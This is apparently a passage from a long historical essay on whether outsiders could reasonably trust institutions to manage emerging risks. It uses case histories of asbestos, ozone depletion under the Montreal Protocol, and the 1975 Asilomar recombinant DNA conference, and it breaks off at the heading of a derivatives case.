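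Deaths from mesothelioma in Great Britain averaged about 2,500 a year in the 2010s, ten times the number in the early 1970s, and have since begun to fall. Most of today's victims breathed asbestos dust between 1950 and 1980, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026). One study it cites attributes 46% of mesotheliomas in men born in the 1940s to building work. None of those men had started work when Merewether was examining mill hands.

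The American government was even slower. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered a phase-out of nearly all asbestos products. A federal appeals court struck down most of the order in 1991 because the agency had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to control the risk, as the law then required. Congress dropped that requirement in 2016. In March 2024 the agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only kind still imported. Industry groups challenged the rule in court, and in the summer of 2025 the agency announced that it would reconsider the rule, then dropped that plan within weeks. The rule gives some chlorine manufacturers until 2036 to convert their last plants, so asbestos was still being used legally in the United States in 2026.

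### The case for the regulators

Once the Home Office had firm evidence, it moved quickly, and the regulations came less than four years after the Glasgow case. Thomas Legge had resigned as the government's senior medical inspector because it would not ban lead paint, and by then he was advising the unions. Even he thought the new rules might make asbestosis almost disappear, and he believed that asbestos had no good substitute. The whole industry employed about 4,300 people in 1931, and inspectors also had to worry about other dusts that were killing more people.

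The rules probably did some good. Merewether wrote in 1942 that deaths after very short exposure no longer occurred. Bartrip adds that inspectors recorded only twice as many asbestosis deaths in 1957 as in 1931, although Britain was using over seven times as much asbestos. But this comparison overstates the benefit of the regulations, because most of the people who died in 1957 had fallen ill from the dust of the 1930s and 1940s, when the industry was smaller. By the late 1960s, new cases of asbestosis had risen from 20 or 30 a year to more than 100.

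During the Second World War, the medical board relaxed its standards because the country needed asbestos and people who could work it. In 1941 it told a weaver named Harvey Hollows that he had asbestosis but let him carry on working. The government could defend that decision during the war, but it is harder to defend leaving him at the loom after the war, until 1952. He died of the disease two years later.

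Early epidemiology also had limits. Smoking was driving up lung cancer across the whole population, which made the contribution of asbestos hard to isolate, and the excess of lung cancers that Selikoff found became statistically clear only after 25 years of follow-up. Asbestos also prevented fires, and as late as 1967 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, argued that it could save more lives than it endangered. But the journal offered little evidence that asbestos was irreplaceable, and many American oil refineries had used mineral wool for insulation since the 1940s. Uncertainty about cancer also did not justify leaving laggers unprotected against asbestosis, which nobody had disputed since 1930.

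### Deference in 1931 and in 1964

At the end of 1931, a member of the public could reasonably have assumed that the authorities were managing the risk from asbestos in the textile mills, because the government had carried out a careful survey and based a new law on it. Nobody could have been expected to foresee mesothelioma.

The assumption that competent institutions were managing the risk was a poor one for ship's laggers and anyone responsible for them. The survey was on sale for one shilling and threepence, and a reader who compared it with the regulations could see that the law did not cover shipboard work and that spinners had fallen ill at dust levels close to the new standard. The unions' questions show that people without medical training could find these problems, but the questions did not change the rules, so even a good check may achieve little. The most useful further precaution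 would have been to set a date for reviewing the risk again. Merewether and Price had supplied both the test and a rough deadline, which fell in the early 1940s. A fair test would have needed records of everyone exposed, including those who had left, but the medical scheme was not collecting them.

By the end of 1964, even an outsider relying entirely on published work could no longer reasonably trust the existing arrangements. Researchers had linked asbestos to two cancers that the regulations did not address. Wagner and Newhouse had found victims among families and neighbours, and Selikoff had shown that asbestosis was widespread among people who used the products. The British rules were 33 years old and still applied mainly to factories, so an official's assurance that the industry was complying with them would not have addressed the cancers or the danger to people outside the factories.

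Acting then would still have prevented a great deal of harm. A study for Greenpeace, cited by Gee and Greenberg, estimated that a Dutch ban on asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have avoided about 34,000 of the 52,600 cases expected between 1969 and 2030. Greenpeace is a campaigning organisation, and the estimate depends on how quickly builders would have switched to other materials. But Britain also used asbestos heavily until about 1980, and a carpenter born in 1945 was only nineteen when Selikoff published, with most of his career ahead of him.

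## Case history: depletion of the ozone layer

Scientists warned on theoretical grounds that certain chemicals could deplete the ozone layer eleven years before anyone reported clear damage, and governments went on to end almost all production of those chemicals. Asbestos, by contrast, had been killing people for decades before governments acted. Few emerging risks have turned out better than ozone depletion, but before 1985 there was much less reason to trust the authorities to manage it than the outcome suggests.

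### How CFCs destroy ozone

A thin layer of ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic gases that neither burn nor poison people. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators from the 1930s, and later in spray cans, foam and cleaning solvents. In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock reported that one of them, CFC-11, was building up in the air over the Atlantic, and wrote that it posed "no conceivable hazard".

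Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know where the gas would end up. Their paper in the journal *Nature* in June 1974 described a chain of events:

1. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground and do not wash out in rain, so they last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere.
2. Intense ultraviolet light there splits off a chlorine atom.
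3. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom and lets the chlorine go: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

Because the reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, a single atom may destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it becomes part of a more stable compound. CFCs also drift upwards slowly, so the damage would continue long after factories stopped making them. Waiting to act until ozone loss had been observed would therefore allow a great deal of further damage.

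### The aerosol ban

The American response began within months. By the end of 1974, the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, had appointed a panel, Congress had held hearings, and an environmental group had petitioned for a ban on CFC spray cans. In 1976 the Academy largely confirmed the theory. It expected an eventual ozone loss of about 7%, though anything from 2% to 20% was possible. It recommended delaying regulation for up to two years to allow more research. Federal agencies announced their plans within weeks, and in 1978 they banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans.

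The American ban on CFCs in spray cans was cheap, even though spray cans accounted for about half of the country's CFC use. Manufacturers could switch to other propellants or sell pumps and roll-ons, and many shoppers had already stopped buying aerosols. Canada, Sweden and Norway passed similar bans. Britain and France, which had large CFC producers, resisted. The European Community settled for a 30% cut in CFC use in aerosols and a limit on factory capacity that was well above current production.

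By the end of 1974, competent people were investigating the problem, at least in the United States, but anyone who assumed that they had it under control was mistaken. One American agency could regulate hairspray and another household cleaners, but none had clear authority over everything that released CFCs. Congress closed that gap in 1977 by letting the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict any substance that might reasonably be expected to harm the stratosphere, though nobody had authority over producers in the rest of the world.

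Most people could still reasonably trust the authorities in 1974. The predicted harm would build up over decades, the Academy was due to publish its findings, and a citizen would lose little by waiting for them. These reasons justified trust for two or three years, but not indefinitely.

### The forecasts shrink

Over the next decade, chemists kept remeasuring the speed of the reactions involved, and the Academy's forecasts moved with the measurements.

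| Academy report | Predicted eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% |
| 1979 | about 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

Pressure to act eased as predictions of ozone loss fell. In 1980 the EPA had proposed capping American production of all CFCs, but the Reagan administration shelved the proposal. DuPont, the largest producer, wound down its search for substitutes. World CFC production had fallen since the mid-1970s, but it began to rise again after 1982 as growing use in refrigeration, foam and solvents offset the reductions from spray-can bans. Diplomats had been discussing a treaty since 1982, but at the end of 1984 no country was bound by an international limit on its CFCs.

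An outsider in 1984 could fairly have concluded that the danger was small, because that was the best available scientific judgment and nobody had predicted the ozone hole soon to be reported over Antarctica. But there was little evidence that anybody was managing the risk. The reassuring forecast was based on roughly constant emissions, while production was growing and nobody had the job of stopping it. At 3% annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years. The forecast of ozone loss had also gone from 7% to 16% and down to 3% in eight years, so it was likely to change again. In November 1984, Michael Prather and colleagues warned in *Nature* that ozone losses could accelerate sharply once chlorine passed a certain level.

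In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, sued the EPA for failing to follow up its own 1980 proposal. The group had read the same documents as everyone else, but judged the risk better than those who weren't worried. It was a poor bet that year to assume that institutions were already managing the problem, though someone could have assumed so without being careless about the science.

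### The hole and the satellite

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at Halley, its station on the Antarctic coast, since 1957. According to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, by UKRI, Britain's research funding agency, the Survey hired the 24-year-old Jonathan Shanklin in 1977, and one of his first main tasks was to check and correct the readings. In May 1985 he, Joseph Farman and Brian Gardiner reported that ozone over Halley each October had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s, and they blamed chlorine from CFCs.

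The Antarctic ozone hole looked nothing like the damage researchers had predicted. The NASA scientists Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that researchers had expected the first losses about 40 kilometres up, where there is little ozone to lose, and thought the total amount overhead would shrink by only about 1% a decade.

The models had left out stratospheric clouds, which form over Antarctica in winter because a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps very cold air. Reactions on the cloud particles turn stable chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight easily breaks apart. When the sun returns in spring, the freed chlorine can destroy most of the ozone at some altitudes within weeks. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed the cloud reactions in 1986, and research flights in 1987 provided the decisive evidence that chlorine was destroying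 the ozone.

NASA's scientists noticed the low ozone readings from their satellite, contrary to a popular account in which a computer threw away years of such readings as errors and nobody noticed the hole until the British paper appeared. The software estimated ozone by comparing each reading with 21 standard profiles, which ran from 200 to 650 Dobson units (100 units would make a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level). It did flag values far outside that range as unreliable, but it kept them.

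Bhartia and McPeters write that data processing was running about nine months late, so their team saw the October 1983 readings only in the summer of 1984, but then spotted the anomaly within hours. After ruling out a fault in the satellite, the team compared its figures with those from the American station at the South Pole, which were about twice as high and looked normal. The South Pole figures were wrong because operators had misread the instrument. Correct readings from October 1984 agreed with the satellite, and in December the team submitted a summary of its results for a conference to be held in Prague the following August. The British published their findings three months before the conference.

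Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own work, and Farman remembered it differently. In an oral history interview, he said that the software had been flagging about 70% of the October data and that "no-one was looking at it". The December 1984 summary is good evidence against him on that point. Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know?*, admits that he told the popular version many times himself. He concludes that the real problem was poor communication between isolated groups of researchers, though he also works for NASA.

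In October 1983, Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre in Virginia to ask whether satellites could confirm the low ozone readings at Halley. The centre handled balloons and rockets, and there is no record that anyone passed his question to the satellite team in Maryland. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, presented low readings from another Antarctic station at a conference in 1984, but hardly anyone took notice. At least four groups, one British, one Japanese and two American, were monitoring Antarctic ozone, but each had only part of the evidence and none was responsible for putting it together.

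### The Montreal Protocol

In March 1985, two months before the British paper, 20 countries and the European Community signed a convention in Vienna to protect the ozone layer. It committed them to research and cooperation but did not limit CFCs. The Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987 set limits, which governments tightened twice within five years.

| Agreement | CFC limits for industrial countries |
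|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at 1986 levels from 1989, then a 20% cut from 1993 and a 50% cut from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut by 1994, complete phase-out by 1996 |

The original cuts would have been too small, because CFCs last so long that chlorine would have kept accumulating in the stratosphere for decades even if every country had complied. The negotiators' main achievement in 1987 was a treaty that was easy to strengthen. Members can tighten the limits on substances already in the treaty without every parliament having to approve a new agreement. They must also review the science on a schedule. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, counts nine comprehensive assessments since 1991, at intervals of no more than four years, with a tenth due at the end of 2026. In Britain, by contrast, the asbestos rules of 1931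 stood for 38 years before the government replaced them.

The industry was unusually easy to regulate. About twenty companies made most of the world's CFCs, and several could also expect to make the substitutes. DuPont made roughly a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2% of its revenue. It came out in favour of international limits in September 1986. It had good commercial reasons, since the EPA was under pressure from the lawsuit to regulate, and a treaty would also bind DuPont's European competitors. But in early March 1988 its chairman was still telling senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month an international panel reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere too, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

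Countries that stayed out of the treaty could not take over the CFC trade, because members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members and later stop selling to them. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help cover the cost. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for the fund over the following three years, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier rounds, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

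Every country has now joined the treaty, and together they have phased out 99.5% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. The first substitutes, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), still damage ozone, though less than CFCs do. The hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that followed do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments added HFCs to the treaty in 2016. Countries are still phasing out HCFCs while cutting back on HFCs, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

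### The world avoided

In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman at NASA simulated what would have happened if nobody had regulated CFCs and production had grown by 3% a year. The simulated world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By then, summer sunshine in a city such as Washington could burn skin in about five minutes. The EPA estimates that the Montreal Protocol will prevent about 443 million skin cancers and 2.3 million resulting deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

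These figures are best read as upper limits, because they assume that governments and companies would have done nothing for decades while the ozone layer collapsed. Estimates over shorter periods depend less on that assumption. In 2015 Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues calculated that without the treaty the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA 2026) reports that the 2026 hole averaged 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. Newman estimates that it could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

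Ozone loss outside the polar regions has been a few per cent. Governments therefore prevented most of the harm they could still avoid in 1987, and by that measure they managed the risk in time. Their record is worse if measured from 1974, because most of the CFCs ever released entered the air after Molina and Rowland's paper that year. An early worldwide cap might have kept the Antarctic hole small.

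### Cheating and gaps

In May 2018 a team led by NOAA's Stephen Montzka reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 25% since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production, so somebody was making it illegally. Within weeks, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, found Chinese foam manufacturers who openly admitted using it. In 2019 researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mostly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government inspected factories and shut down illegal plants. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level, and scientists expected little delay to the recovery of the ozone layer.

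The illegal production had gone on for roughly five years before the finding became public, and correcting it took about another year. Scientists discovered it through independent air measurements, not national reports, and could locate the source because two stations happened to be downwind. Illegal production in a region without such stations would have been much harder to trace.

Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a warning from the World Meteorological Organization that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing. At Kigali, members discussed new monitoring stations in regions that have few but could not agree on how to run them. They also faced an unexplained gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas.

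Legal uses are a larger problem for ozone. The treaty exempted CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use as feedstock, the raw material for other products. Negotiators believed that only about 0.5% would escape and that the practice would decline. Instead, feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the share that escapes at about 3.6% and estimate that these emissions could delay ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by seven years. In November 2025 the treaty's members postponed a decision on feedstocks, IISD reported. The feedstock exemption was the same kind of mistake that British officials made with ships' laggers in 1931, when they wrote an exemption without knowing how much exposure it would leave, although in the ozone case scientists were still checking the assumption.

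The last full assessment, from 2022, projected that if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full version of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year. A single season is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in recent decades, according to WMO (2026), while a strong polar vortex made the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of records. NOAA still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century.

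### How much was luck?

This history supports two different lessons. One is that institutions worked, because scientists gave a warning, governments listened, and a well-designed treaty solved the problem. The other is that the institutions had stalled by 1984 and recovered only because of an unplanned discovery and DuPont's change of position. MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, considered the case as a possible precedent for AI policy in *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* and noted that people disagree about whether the response was prompt.

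The British discovery of the ozone hole mattered less to the timing than the rescue story implies. NASA was going to present the same hole in Prague three months later, and Schmidt argues that the South Pole or Japanese researchers would soon have found it too. The treaty talks had begun three years before the discovery. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled that delegates at Montreal left the hole out of their discussions because nobody had yet proved its cause, though they must still have had it in mind. The hole probably mattered most afterwards, when governments went from a 50% cut to a complete ban in under three years. Without visible damage, they might have kept the weaker target for much longer.

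DuPont changed its position partly because of the threat of regulation. The company stopped looking for substitutes when regulation seemed unlikely and supported limits when it seemed close. The threat came from the 1977 law, which Congress had passed in response to the original warning, and from campaigners who sued to enforce it. Institutions had therefore helped bring about DuPont's change, although officials had to be sued before they used the powers they already had.

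Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than the chlorine in CFCs does. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, thought it was lucky that the chemical industry had not developed bromine compounds instead. If it had, he argued, a hole could have opened over the whole planet in the 1970s, before anyone knew enough chemistry to explain it.

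## Case history: recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species, and some of them feared that an experiment could start an epidemic. Leading researchers persuaded their colleagues to stop the riskiest work until they had agreed on safety rules, although the work had not harmed anyone. Unlike the chemists who warned about CFCs, who had to convince governments and manufacturers, the biologists controlled the activity they were worried about. The dangers they feared turned out to be very small, which makes it hard to tell how much their rules achieved.

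### Joining genes

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different sources, often from different species. By 1973 biologists could make it in four steps:

1. A restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at particular points, opens up a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA.
2. The same enzyme cuts a piece of DNA from another organism. Some of these enzymes leave matching "sticky" ends on both.
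3. The ends pair up, and a second enzyme seals the joins.
4. A bacterium takes in the new plasmid and copies it each time it divides.

The bacterium was usually *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which is cheap to grow and multiplies fast. Laboratories used a strain called K-12, which came from a hospital patient in the 1920s. Other strains live in the human gut, and bacteria can pass plasmids to one another, so an escaped gene might spread.

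Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, counts eleven hazards that scientists were discussing by 1973. They worried that gut bacteria might acquire genes from a cancer virus, or that harmful bacteria might become resistant to antibiotics. The Stanford biologist Allan Campbell thought there was a tiny chance that new nitrogen-fixing bacteria would upset natural chemical cycles, and considered that risk more important than a few thousand extra cancer deaths.

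### From a phone call to a moratorium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His team planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*. In June 1971 his student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop in New York, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment that autumn. Fredrickson was not a neutral historian, because he ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, when it issued its rules on recombinant DNA.

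Competition made such restraint difficult. In August 1971 Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, hesitated to share some hybrid viruses with laboratories that had not agreed to take precautions. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, listed ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. Lewis sent samples a month later, and NIH eventually introduced the kind of agreement Lewis had wanted.

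In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a Gordon Conference, an informal scientific meeting, how easily a new enzyme could splice DNA. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and *Science* published their letter in September. The Academy asked Paul Berg to lead a committee, and in July 1974 its members asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the paper that made this request, acknowledged that it was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

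Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that everyone complied with the moratorium, though no law required it. Her evidence comes largely from the organisers, who might not have heard about a secret breach. Still, the field was so small that other scientists quickly noticed new results, and anyone who broke the moratorium would have gained little if they could not publish.

### Four days at Asilomar

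The committee had also called for an international meeting, which took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. It had 155 participants, including 21 journalists, according to the *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues. Attendance was by invitation, and the journalists agreed not to file stories until the meeting ended.

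The scientists were experts on genes, but many knew little about epidemics. After one working group proposed an elaborate set of safeguards, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked which of its members had experience handling organisms that could cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that probably none of them had enough. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without the proposed restrictions. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, asked whether anyone believed the work carried no hazard.

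On the third evening, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained what scientists and their universities might owe if an experiment injured somebody. By several accounts, his talk frightened the audience into wanting an agreement. The organisers spent the night drafting one. They had hoped to avoid a formal vote, but participants insisted on one, and only four or five people opposed the final text. The next day, NIH's new advisory committee adopted it as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

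### Two kinds of containment

In *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out the principle that precautions should match the estimated risk. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory, while biological containment relies on bacteria and plasmids that can hardly survive or spread outside it.

| Risk | Typical experiment | Physical containment | Biological containment |
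|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Ordinary strains |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates spray | Ordinary strains until safer ones are available |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves, filters, air pressure that keeps germs from drifting out | Weakened strains only |
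| High | Work that could create a severe danger to health or the environment | Air locks, showers, treatment of all air and waste | Strains that have passed rigorous tests |

Scientists were not to do some experiments at all, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs and cloning toxin genes.

Both kinds of containment were needed because neither was perfect. Under the full NIH guidelines of June 1976, no more than one in 100 million cells of a weakened strain should keep the new DNA going in conditions like those outside the lab. A litre of culture can hold a trillion bacteria, so spilling a litre could still leave about 10,000 survivors. The weakened strains also proved hardier than scientists had believed.

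### The danger shrinks

Even after the agreement, residents and some scientists fought over new laboratories in several university towns, and members of Congress drafted bills to control the research. Meanwhile, evidence grew that the danger was small. Anderson and a colleague, William Smith, had presented experiments at Asilomar suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. In 1977 specialists at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that there was no serious prospect of K-12 causing an epidemic. A working paper at Asilomar had contained similar calculations, but Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for people to absorb them.

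The NIH virologists Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe then led a direct test of the kind of danger Pollack had feared. They put the DNA of the polyoma virus into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. The mice did not become infected. The experiment, published in 1979, covered only one virus and could not rule out every danger, but polyoma was a good choice because it is closely related to SV40 and very small amounts of it can infect a mouse.

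NIH first relaxed its rules substantially at the end of 1978 and kept relaxing them as experience grew. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and some American high schools taught them.

### Management, a small risk or luck?

Grace did her study for MIRI, whose researchers wanted to know whether Asilomar was a useful precedent for preparing for dangers from AI. She asked how similar the two cases were, how successful the conference had been and what else MIRI could learn from it. She found that both cases involved new and complicated risks with little chance to learn from mistakes. But eminent biologists had led the response in the 1970s, and they were worried about experiments they could already do.

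Grace concluded that the organisers achieved most of their immediate aims, since laboratories observed the moratorium and largely followed the guidelines. They did not avert a disaster, because the one they feared was almost certainly never going to happen. Grace could not establish whether the scientists should have known this in 1975, and experts still disagree. She found no strong evidence that the world had been close to danger, and no strong argument for safety that the scientists had clearly missed. MIRI published her conclusions with a note that nobody had separately vetted them.

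The best explanation for the good outcome is that the risk was small. If strict rules had been preventing serious accidents, accidents should have followed when NIH relaxed the rules and the number of experiments soared. Biologists also learned that bacteria pick up foreign DNA in nature all the time, so the new combinations were less unnatural than they had seemed. This evidence is strongest for ordinary experiments with harmless strains and weak for work with dangerous germs and toxin genes, which laboratories still handle under strict containment.

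Good management made less difference to the outcome, but the decision to pause was still sensible. The moratorium lasted only seven months and covered a limited set of experiments. The organisers expected to revise the rules, and wrote that many hazards might prove "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect". The rules also did some good even though the main danger was small. Many newcomers to the field were biochemists who had never learned to handle germs, and some sucked up liquids containing viruses through glass tubes with only a cotton plug for protection. Berg and the geneticist George Church count better laboratory safety among the conference's most important results, although Grace does not say how many infections it prevented.

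If the danger had been real, the rules might not have been enough. Grace imagines a laboratory from which organisms escape about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the precautions halve the harm, but if it can destroy civilisation, they only delay that by about a month. She also doubts whether scientists eager to resume their work would have agreed to stop for good without strong proof of danger.

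The warning arose partly by luck. Nobody at NIH was responsible for spotting Berg's experiment, and Pollack heard about it only because Mertz attended his workshop. The field was also small enough for a few respected people to influence everyone in it. Most importantly, the scientists were lucky that the first organisms they made turned out not to be harmful, since in 1974 they could not rule out a serious danger.

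By the scoring used for the other cases, the fear of epidemics from K-12 was therefore close to a false positive, though it was reasonable and acting on it sacrificed little. The scientists deserve credit for stopping to check, but their success is weak evidence that similar arrangements would contain a dangerous technology.

### The scientists' own rules

The people who wrote the rules had a strong interest in continuing the research. Several of them noticed that colleagues tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake. The organisers chose whom to invite, wrote the agreement and edited it again after the vote.

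Some participants thought the organisers had been too cautious. Boyer called the conference "a nightmare", and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the splicing method with him, said that people had been afraid to disagree. But Boyer and Cohen also had money at stake. Cobb (2025) recounts in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that a few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that the two men's universities had secretly applied for a patent on the technique. Cobb argues that if the news had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

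The public had almost no say at the conference, although the presence of journalists made it less secretive. A group called Science for the People sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until there was wider public participation, but the conference never formally discussed it. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT and set up a review board made up mostly of people who were not scientists. After months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the research with some extra safeguards. Its members reached much the same conclusion as the experts, which suggests that lay people could have taken part earlier without ruining the process.

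In *Taking responsibility*, the science-policy scholar Hurlbut (2025) argues that this kind of self-regulation may win public acquiescence for a while but has ultimately bred distrust. It is hard to say how much of that distrust came from Asilomar, because other events also damaged trust in biotechnology. But some of Asilomar's organisers came to doubt the model. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) describes a meeting in 2000, which many of the organisers attended, where participants agreed that the model no longer suited a field with strong commercial interests and polarised public opinion.

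The NIH guidelines also had limited reach. They were a condition of funding but voluntary for companies, like many of the safety commitments AI companies make today. David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organisers, told Grace that everyone in industry obeyed them anyway. This is plausible, since companies feared lawsuits and could afford good facilities, but it is an organiser's recollection forty years later. Even the funding condition did not guarantee compliance. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the resulting clones.

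### What Asilomar left out

At the opening session, Baltimore announced that the conference would not discuss biological weapons or the genetic engineering of people. Berg later said that participants felt they had no control over germ warfare. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, many also thought that diplomats had settled the matter. Countries had begun signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons, in 1972. It came into force a month after Asilomar but provided for no routine inspections.

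The Soviet Union joined the treaty while secretly building up a huge weapons programme. Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in the programme. On the last day, a spokesman for the delegation told the meeting that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

Former officials of the Soviet weapons programme have since said that its scientists engineered plague and anthrax bacteria to resist antibiotics. This was close to the first type of experiment that Berg's committee had asked scientists worldwide to put off, except that it used deadly germs and the resistance was intended. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

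The anthrax at Sverdlovsk was a natural strain, so the deaths are not evidence about the added danger of genetic engineering. Baltimore still thinks that natural germs make more promising weapons, and told Grace that worry about engineered germs probably distracted people from natural ones. A few biologists in California also could not have stopped a secret Soviet programme. They had good reason to limit their agenda, since they had only four days and could at least regulate their own experiments. But it would have been a mistake to conclude from the success of the laboratory rules that somebody was also controlling the weapons.

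### The anniversary

About 300 people, including social scientists, activists and artists, met at Asilomar in February 2025 to discuss the future of biotechnology. This time the agenda included biological weapons. The participants eventually published 27 "entreaties", or requests for action, each supported by at least 10% of them. Signing an entreaty did not commit anyone to act. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) contrasts the entreaties with the 1975 agreement, in which scientists accepted limits that NIH could turn into rules.

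Despite the wider guest list, participants neglected some important subjects. Cobb, who attended, reports little discussion of experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and none of gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. The organisers had raised the virus experiments and invited critics of gene drives, so these gaps were not deliberate.

Agreement would also be harder to enforce now. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that very few people did this work in 1975, whereas the tools are now cheap and widespread. Rice University gives the example of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers had left viruses that infect people out of the training data, but within a month of its release a user had added them back and posted the new version online.

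### Deference in February 1975

Anyone who trusted the new arrangements at the end of the conference was relying on different institutions for different parts of the risk.

| Part of the risk | Who was managing it in February 1975 | Was deference reasonable? |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents in laboratories with NIH funding | NIH, using the Asilomar agreement | Yes |
| Accidents in company laboratories | The companies, under no binding rules | Only for a short time |
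| Large-scale use in industry and farming | Nobody yet, though the agreement mentioned it | Not for long |
| Genetic engineering of people | No institution with clear responsibility | No |
| Biological weapons | Governments, under a treaty without routine inspections | No |

For accidents in NIH-funded laboratories, most of the five claims behind deference held up well. The scientists knew about the danger and had already stopped work because of it. NIH could withhold funding, and everyone involved feared lawsuits and tougher laws. The experts' information was the weak point because they were guessing at the risk, but they had said so openly and planned to revise the rules. It was less clear how anyone would check compliance. The draft agreement included a section on monitoring, but the participants never discussed it and the organisers left it out of the final statement. A careful outsider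 could have trusted NIH for the time being and asked a year later who was inspecting the laboratories.

No outsider could have known about the Soviet programme or the patent application. But Baltimore had announced in front of journalists that Asilomar would exclude weapons, and anyone could read the treaty and see that it provided for no routine inspections. Asilomar gave good reason for reassurance to people who worried mainly about an accident at Stanford, but people who worried about germ warfare could see from the agenda that it gave them none.

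## Case history: over-the-counter derivatives

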